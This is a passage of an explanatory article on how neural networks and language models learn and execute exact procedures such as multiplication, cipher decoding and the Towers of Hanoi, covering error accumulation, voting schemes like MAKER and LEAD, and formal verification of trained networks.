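Reinforcement learning solved the problem within a few rounds. Long answers are always right and short ones are right only half the time, so rewarding correct answers makes long ones more common. In the simplest version, which trains only on the model's correct answers, the odds of a long answer double each round. A 25% share of long answers grows to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100%, except in some runs where reinforcement learning began too early or used unsuitable settings.

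In this case, reinforcement learning made an existing ability dominant rather than creating a new one. Without worked examples in the training data, there would have been no long answers to reward. Still, the same procedure raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from about 0% to 100%.

### Two networks that multiply

Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. The k-th digit of the product, cₖ, comes from adding the digit products that belong in that place, together with the carry from the place before:

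- sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i and j with i + j = k
- tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, with r₋₁ = 0
- cₖ = tₖ mod 10, the last digit of tₖ
- rₖ = ⌊tₖ/10⌋, the carry.

For 12 × 34, s₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 and nothing carries. Then s₁ = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and the carry 1. Adding that carry to s₂ = 1 × 3 = 3 gives 4, so the product is 408. When both numbers have four digits, c₃ depends on ten digit products and c₆ on all sixteen. The running total tₖ contains everything the earlier places contribute to the later ones.

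Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a network with two layers and four attention heads per layer got fewer than 1% of the products right. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better. (They also cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after training on multiplication, so size can help, but it did not make the model exact.)

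The two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers changed only the training. At first, each example included the partial products and running sums of long multiplication. The researchers then removed eight symbols of this working in each epoch, or pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. The network had to compute the missing steps in its internal vectors. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies this method, known as implicit chain of thought, mathematically, using parity as an example. The parity of four secret bits is split into a tree of two-bit parities, and blanks gradually replace the written results.

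The 100% comes from a test of 1,000 products, so the network may still get others wrong. But the result shows that two layers are enough to get almost all products right, so ordinary training did not fail for lack of capacity.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network works. In the first layer, each attention head reads a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at some position in the text. In the second layer, the heads collect the relevant products from those positions. For example, c₂ depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The network stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and the other two products at the position of b₂. The network also represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. Even digits lie on one pentagon and odd digits on the other, and a digit's place on its pentagon gives its remainder after division by 5,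 which together with its parity identifies the digit.

The network that failed had no such structure. Changing an early digit of a question did not affect the middle digits of its answer as it should. A linear formula could read the running total tₖ from the successful network's internal vectors much more accurately than from those of the failed network. During ordinary training, the failed network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, and c₂ later, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. Its loss stopped improving, although these four digits were the only ones still producing gradients. By the end, it got about 81% of individual digits right but few whole products.

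Based on this diagnosis, the researchers attached a linear formula to two attention heads in the second layer and added its error in predicting tₖ to the training loss. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. This result supports their explanation that the network had lacked a way to carry information from early digits to later ones. The method also requires knowing which intermediate quantity matters, and the researchers took that from the multiplication algorithm.

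### Was the difficulty ever in the task?

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication only seems to require connections between distant digits because researchers write the numbers in a line and expect an answer after a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

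Wei's system multiplies binary numbers on a grid. For two n-bit numbers, the cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ, and there are n empty rows for carries. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder of its value after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the first column goes from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary with the lowest place first.

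A neural network with 321 parameters learned this rule. It is a cellular automaton, which means that it applies the same rule to every cell at once, using only the cell and its eight neighbours, and repeats this until nothing changes. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, which took 15 seconds. It was then correct on every tested product of numbers of up to 4,096 bits. All ten runs from different random starting weights succeeded. Five other architectures, including three transformers, used the same grid and the same training, and their accuracy fell to zero on larger grids. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly but could not repeat them reliably. (That is hard to believe of the smallest one, which reads only one cell at a time and so has no information about what is arriving from its neighbours.)

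The designer, however, supplied much of the algorithm:

- **The digit products.** The grid contains every aᵢbⱼ from the start, already arranged by place. The network only has to add them up.
- **Parity.** For each cell, the network receives its value v and also cos(πv), which is +1 for even values and −1 for odd ones. It therefore does not have to work out remainders by itself.
- **Error correction.** The system rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which stops small errors from building up.
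- **The correct next step.** In training, the exact rule generates the grid at some random stage of the calculation and provides the right values for the following step. The network never has to discover a procedure from final answers.
- **Enough time.** The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, to 4,106 for 4,096 bits. A transformer that answers in one pass has the same few layers for every length.

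Wei acknowledges that any computation can be broken into local steps, so the existence of such steps proves little. His test is whether the new arrangement also gives a simpler rule and better generalisation. But the count of 321 parameters leaves out the work that went into the grid and the parity signal. The carries still have to cross the whole number, now one cell at a time. This replaces a long connection with a long calculation, much as written steps do for parity.

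The Neural GPU, the earlier system that failed on sums with long carries, suggests how much the step-by-step labels matter. It is also a cellular automaton, but it was trained only on questions and answers. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), it needed about 200,000 examples, and its success depended heavily on the random starting weights. On difficult inputs, it multiplied reliably only up to 8 bits, although its training included numbers of up to 20 bits. The Neural GPU also lacked Wei's grid of products, which may explain part of the difference. Training Wei's network on final answers alone would separate the two effects.

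A learner that is given the steps does not need the grid. Papazov and colleagues trained their tape-reading networks on step-by-step recordings of calculations with numbers of at most five digits. Some of the networks then correctly multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, in both decimal and binary. Success varied with the training schedule, and more training did not always help. The researchers also built faulty controllers that reproduce the recordings, so even step-by-step examples do not fully determine the right procedure.

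Wei's experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that how hard multiplication is to learn depends on the layout, architecture and training signal as well as the task. It does not show that a network would find the easy version by itself. Anyone who can label every step correctly already has a program that multiplies.

The local design does make a guarantee easier to get. Above 16 bits, Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length, too few to rule out rare failures like the Neural GPU's. But under the correct rule no cell ever holds a value above 3. Counting the marker for the edge of the grid, each cell has five possible states, so a block of nine cells has fewer than two million possible arrangements. A computer could check the network's answer on all of them. If every answer was right, the network would multiply numbers of any length correctly, for the same reason that a finite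 set of tests was enough for the recursive sorting program.

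## Language models on exact tasks: likely answers and accumulating slips

Researchers trained each of the multiplication networks for a single job. Language models are trained on text of every kind, and people mostly use them by stating a rule in words and expecting the model to follow it. Even when the rule is a complete specification and a short procedure for following it exists, the model's answers tend to drift towards text that is common in general, and small slips tend to accumulate over many steps.

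### A bridge of their owl

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from z back to a. Decoding "bjy" with a shift of 13 means numbering the letters from 1 to 26 and subtracting 13 from each, then adding 26 if the result is below 1. The b is 2, which becomes −11 and then 15, or o. The j is 10, which becomes −3 and then 23, or w. The y is 25, which becomes 12, or l, so the word is "owl". Unlike a birthday, the answer follows from a rule that works for any input.

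In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a message in this cipher that decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 got one letter wrong, writing "own" instead of "owl", which turned an odd sentence into a sensible one.

The researchers had predicted such errors from the way language models learn, which is mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. Such a model favours the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

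P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an output fits the coded message, and the second how common the output is as text. If a model had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, and the second would not matter. A trained model's estimates are imperfect, so several outputs remain possible. Suppose a model rates "owl" as fitting "bjy" 20 times better than "own" does, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely after "a bridge of their". The model would then favour "own" by 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models do this calculation, only that their behaviour should resemble it.

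To test the prediction, the researchers prepared three sets of sentences. The first set contained likely sentences from a news site. For the second, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and for the third, they also shuffled the words. The cipher works the same way for all three, so a system that simply applied the rule would score equally on each. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The researchers also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty.

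| Task for GPT-4 | First version | Correct | Second version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | likely sentence | 51% | unlikely sentence | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | likely sentence | 97% | unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | likely sentence | 83% | unlikely sentence | 28% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
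| Sort numbers | ascending order | 82% | descending order | 80% |
| Multiply, then add | × 9/5, + 32 | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |

The two sorting rows are the most informative. A sorting program needs only one reversed comparison to sort the other way, but GPT-4 did far worse on reverse alphabetical order. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. They mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and there the gap disappears, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself. (The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no particular use.)

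The less a model has learned about a rule, the more the second factor should dominate. A shift of 10 is rare online, and GPT-4 decoded one message with that shift, a sentence about a university professor, as the opening of "To be or not to be".

### Reasoning models

Those results are now dated. GPT-4 is from 2023, and McCoy and colleagues mostly asked it for an answer without any working. They claimed only that some inputs are harder for such models than others, not that the models can't do the tasks.

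In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, o1 got 92% right when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost vanished. o1 formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from the second letters of words, against 100% from the first letters. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with i. o1 also wrote more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers, even when it got them right.

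Today's models are much stronger than o1, so these percentages don't apply to them. The testing method is still useful, because a developer who tests a model only on ordinary sentences cannot tell from a high score whether the model applies the rule or guesses well from context.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, worked out how much a model does of each. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter strings, writing down each decoded letter before giving the whole word. Some answers were real words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". Using all 25 possible shifts let them separate three influences.

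- **Probability.** GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was.
- **Memorisation.** Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers and which is by far the commonest shift online.
- **Noisy reasoning.** Apart from that jump, accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy to undo by moving one letter forward, so a shift of n takes the smaller of n and 26 − n steps. Accuracy would follow this pattern if each small step had some chance of going wrong.

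GPT-4 sometimes replaced the answer it had worked out with a more likely one. When the shift was 4 and the correct answer was nonsense, it wrote all the letters correctly in 21 cases out of 100, but gave a different final answer in 14 of those 21. The same tendency helped when the answer was a real word. In 34 cases out of 100, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter and still finished with the right word. Tests on real words therefore make a model look better at following the rule than it is.

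GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. Writing out the letters also helped. When told to work through the same steps but write an asterisk for each letter, GPT-4 was only about as accurate as when it wrote no steps at all.

### Why long procedures fail

If each step of a procedure succeeds independently with probability p and no mistake is repaired, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The usual example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and a player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes without error about 36% of the time. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves,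 and the same player's chance is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵.

The formula also gives the number of steps a system can complete with probability s, which is ln s / ln p. A system with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693, and at 99.99% to 6,931. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

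In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave the puzzle to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the models did well up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) note in *LEAD* that giving the models the solution strategy hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as evidence that these models don't really reason. In a reply, Opus and Lawsen reported that the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle. Sinha and colleagues added that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and concluded that they fail at execution, which means carrying out a plan they already have.

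The second reading fits the facts better, but a constant rate of slips cannot fully explain them. If a model solves six disks (63 moves) 90% of the time, pⁿ predicts a gentle decline, to 81% for seven disks and 65% for eight. A sudden drop to zero suggests that mistakes become more frequent as the task goes on.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words and gives each a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of this group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen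 below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy may fall because the conversation grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but did worse as the share of errors increased.

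Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It resembles models' tendency to produce likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to it. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it, and Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even the largest models could add no more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025. The task is easier than it sounds because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate groups, whereas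 each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before.

### A horizon at twenty to thirty steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the transformer architecture limits extended reasoning. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their main test, a model must put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbouring items, and write out the list after each swap. The puzzles need between 1 and 60 swaps.

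The researchers tested twelve models, including o3, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They define the horizon as the number of required swaps at which accuracy falls to 50%. For their main group of models, it was between 19 and 31. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, models working alone solved 17% to 42%. With a program that finds the shortest solution, they solved 76% to 94%. The program solves the entire puzzle, so the models only had to call it and report its answer, and their remaining failures came from formatting and copying. The models did better with the program at every puzzle length, including lengths below the horizon.

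Guo and colleagues describe the decline with an error rate that rises at each step d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + gd.

The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−ε₀m − gm(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o they estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001, so the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% over 20 steps. They chose these values to match the measured curve, so although the formula gives exactly the 34% success rate they measured at 30 steps, this shows a good fit and not a successful prediction. A constant error rate fits much worse, which supports the finding that mistakes become more frequent. For a 95% chance of success, the formula allows only 2.4 steps.

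The architectural explanation is less well supported than the measurements. The theory defines g as the rate at which attention decays, γ, divided by a length over which the model can still use its earlier steps. The data determine only this ratio, and the researchers assumed the separate values, 0.15 and 150. They found that attention spreads more thinly as reasoning goes on, but they estimate that this accounts for about 11% of the rise in errors, and they did not measure the rest. Their bound on what attention can carry would not limit the model either, since it allows about 18,000 bits per layer for a model of GPT-4o's presumed size, and an arrangement of 16 items takes 44 bits. Training a model on 5,000 optimal solutions gained only 0.9 percentage points, but they tried this on just one model, with 8 billion parameters.

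Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), not counting hidden reasoning, and the o3 models ran at medium effort. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may explain part of the decline on the longest puzzles. It cut off few answers in a sample they examined, but they didn't count how many it cut off overall. The horizon is best read as a measurement of these models under these conditions. GPT-5's 2,176 additions show how much the figure can change with a different task, where the model doesn't have to find the steps itself.

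### A million moves without an error

The strongest response to this pessimism came from Meyerson and colleagues, whose system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. MAKER has three parts.

Each call gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which are passed to the next call. No call contains a long history, so earlier reasoning cannot mislead the model in later calls.

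**Voting.** The system asks for the same move several times and accepts the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. Take p = 99.9% again. With k = 2, the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 35%. With k = 3, it is 99.9%. Each further vote of lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

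The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, and asks the model again. Roughly one answer in 1,000 was wrong in responses below about 700 tokens, compared with about one in ten in longer responses. In one of the longer responses, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves when there should have been one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit. Bad formatting is also a sign that an answer may be wrong. The program that reads the answers also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which is the same permutation test needed to check sorting.

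The voting formula assumes independent errors. Some errors were not independent, which is the main reason discarding answers mattered. It reduced the number of moves for which the first two answers were both wrong. One move still needed 18 votes before the right answer won. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the wrong answers for that move made a small-scale systematic error, mistaking disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk.

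The method is expensive. Three votes for each move come to more than three million calls. The shortest response in the first round had 256 tokens, so the run must have produced roughly 800 million tokens or more. In theory, the cost of solving n steps grows in proportion to n ln n. If each call handled several moves, the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would have to match to count as votes for the same answer. The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini after estimating the total cost from a sample of moves. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but GPT-4.1-mini was much cheaper overall, and they estimate that it saved thousands of dollars.

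### When the votes agree on the wrong move

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. If a wrong answer is more common, more votes make it more likely to win. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

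Pushkin and Abbé tested language models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces a side need only 195, compared with more than a million for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The researchers gave the models the optimal strategy and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, so voting could correct its errors. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. A procedure that looks only at the current position cannot go back after such an error.

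This is the cost of breaking a task up too far. Their system, LEAD, keeps the short calls but adds some context where the model seems unsure:

1. It asks for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they differ, it asks the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
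4. From the remaining sequences, it takes the move for the current position and counts votes until one answer leads by three.

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, and the model may then go back and correct the move. A move that is hard as the first in a sequence may also be easier as the second. For o4-mini, eight-move sequences made the easy moves slightly less reliable and the hardest ones more reliable. They also take much more computation than single moves, so LEAD uses them only for disagreements.

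With 11 pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs using single calls, 76% using voting and 100% using LEAD. With 12 pieces a side, it solved 0%, 16% and 56%. LEAD also solved 76% of runs with 13 pieces a side. Using GPT-5.2, it solved 80% of runs with 17 pieces a side, where the puzzle takes 323 moves.

LEAD also misses some errors, because it never re-examines a unanimous answer. If o4-mini makes the same wrong move 90% of the time, 13 answers will all give that move about a quarter of the time. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly have trouble with different moves, so combining several models might help more than querying one model again. Agreement is not a sound check in either system, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

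### What someone has to supply

The specification of the Towers of Hanoi includes the legal moves and the final position, but not a way to get there. Meyerson and colleagues, and Pushkin and Abbé, added a strategy, a decision about what counts as one step, and a description of all the information the next call needs. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues also supplied every number and the order in which to look them up. Guo and colleagues let the model choose the swaps when it worked alone, and in the other condition gave it a program that already solved the problem.

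The strategy in the million-step prompt has two rules. If the last move did not involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. Anyone who can write these rules can also write a short program that follows them without error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the puzzle as a test of whether models can carry out very long tasks, and it does test that. But the method would be most useful for tasks whose steps need judgement and for which nobody can write the program. In such tasks, two good answers may be worded differently, which makes votes harder to count, and at some steps the model may give no single answer most often.

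In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini do the splitting too. The model proposed ways to divide a problem in two and voted on the proposals, then solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of pairs of six-digit numbers. So a model can find at least some of the steps by itself, although multiplication is an easy test because many textbooks explain how to break it up.

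## Proving properties of a trained network

Voting made errors rare enough for MAKER to get through a million moves, but it guaranteed nothing about the next run. Network verification aims at a guarantee, in the form of a theorem about the trained network f that covers every input in a region:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)),

where X is the region and ψ is the condition on the output. In practice a verifier looks for the opposite, an input in X for which ψ fails. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, if such a counterexample exists, the property is false, and if the verifier can show that none exists, the property is proved. The region usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about whole sets of them at once.

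### A proof for a very small network

Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The larger of them is then at most 1, so let the property be that the output y never exceeds 1. On this region the last two terms are simply x₂, which leaves one ReLU unit to analyse:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

The method that needs the least computation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding x₂, also between 0 and 1, puts y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two terms as independent. For y to reach 2, x₂ would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

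This slack grows quickly in deep networks. To spread the work over two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use interval bounds for some intermediate values. Their final bounds were off by about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

A tighter method, called CROWN, replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so that the bounds remain formulas in the original inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

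ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 but still not tight enough.

Splitting the problem into two cases finishes the proof. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU outputs 0, so y = x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so y = x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

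### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer if they have enough time, automate this procedure under the name of branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the region. If they satisfy the property, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If none does, split the region in two, either by fixing one ReLU as on or off or by cutting the range of an input. Then repeat the procedure on both parts.

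A verifier that stops after the first step is still sound, since it never reports a false property as proved, but it will fail to prove some true properties.

Only units whose input can be either positive or negative need splitting. With k of them there may be 2ᵏ cases, or more than a quadrillion for 50 units. Good bounds let a verifier resolve most branches early, and the fastest tools compute bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017, when they introduced the early verifier Reluplex.

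Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows why verification is hard. The puzzle is to make each of many variables true or false so that every clause on a list holds, for example "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. For inputs between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) penalises values in between, because it is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. A network that adds up all these terms outputs 0 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output is positive for all such inputs could therefore quickly decide whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that.

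### Advice for pilots

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives five numbers about the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

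Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

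A refutation here is a specific encounter in which the network breaks a rule that its designers can read and agree with. The proofs are also useful, but the specifications they cover are partial. None of the ten properties defines the right advisory for every encounter, and none implies that aircraft following the advisories will stay apart, because that also depends on how aircraft move and how pilots respond.

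### The scale of current tools

Verification has grown since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported that eight teams took part in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, thirteen tools competed on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two people produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

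The largest network had 138 million parameters but only 18 queries, some of which let only one pixel of the image vary. Gopher, the language model that generated the question "What's 6?", is about 2,000 times larger. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the query sets.

| Queries about | Number | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
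| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers in every allowed state | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small image classifiers, short time limit | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

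(The proportions depend on which queries the proposers chose. Some removed the easy ones, and the set of classifiers trained to be easy to verify deliberately includes cases that had defeated α,β-CROWN before.)

Verification can produce only the results in the last three columns, which are a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It does not make an unsuited learner succeed. In the set with the short time limit, the tool mostly found that the classifiers were not robust, and a faster tool would only have established this sooner. If someone tried to verify the transformer that failed to learn the middle digits of a product, the result would be a counterexample. It could be added to the training data, as in the adversarial training of Ziegler and colleagues, but it would still be an open question whether the learner could find a correct network.

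Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, but this lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%.

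Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong verdict or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and one unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. To catch such errors, one set of queries contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find, and another consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

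### Robust and wrong

About two thirds of the queries in the main track concern local robustness, which requires that small changes to one particular input do not change a classifier's answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that local robustness is popular because it is difficult to specify anything more for images and text.

Local robustness is much weaker than correctness. A network that mistakes a particular dog for a cat is locally robust there if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Competition queries avoid this by using the correct label, but each proof then covers only images very close to one labelled image. A second photograph of the same dog, taken a moment later, is far outside that range. One set of queries in the competition concerns a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.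 The two networks in another set classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving their robustness does not improve that accuracy.

Some of the other queries relate more directly to a system's purpose, such as whether a network that looks up database records stays within its permitted error, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. These networks have few inputs, each with a physical or numerical meaning, and people can write down what the networks should do.

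### A drug that must not build up

A property of a network is more useful when someone proves what follows from it. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, damages the kidneys if the dose is too high and leaves the infection untreated if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours, then proved that, in a mathematical model of the body, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, however long treatment lasts.

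The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. Its inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It learned from a simulation of 50 patients treated according to a simple rule.

The model treats the body as a single container. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

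where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume over which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a single peak and then falls. The timing of the peak does not depend on the dose, and its height is proportional to the dose, so it can be written κD, with κ a fixed number for each patient.

If f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, the property to verify is

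c + κf(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

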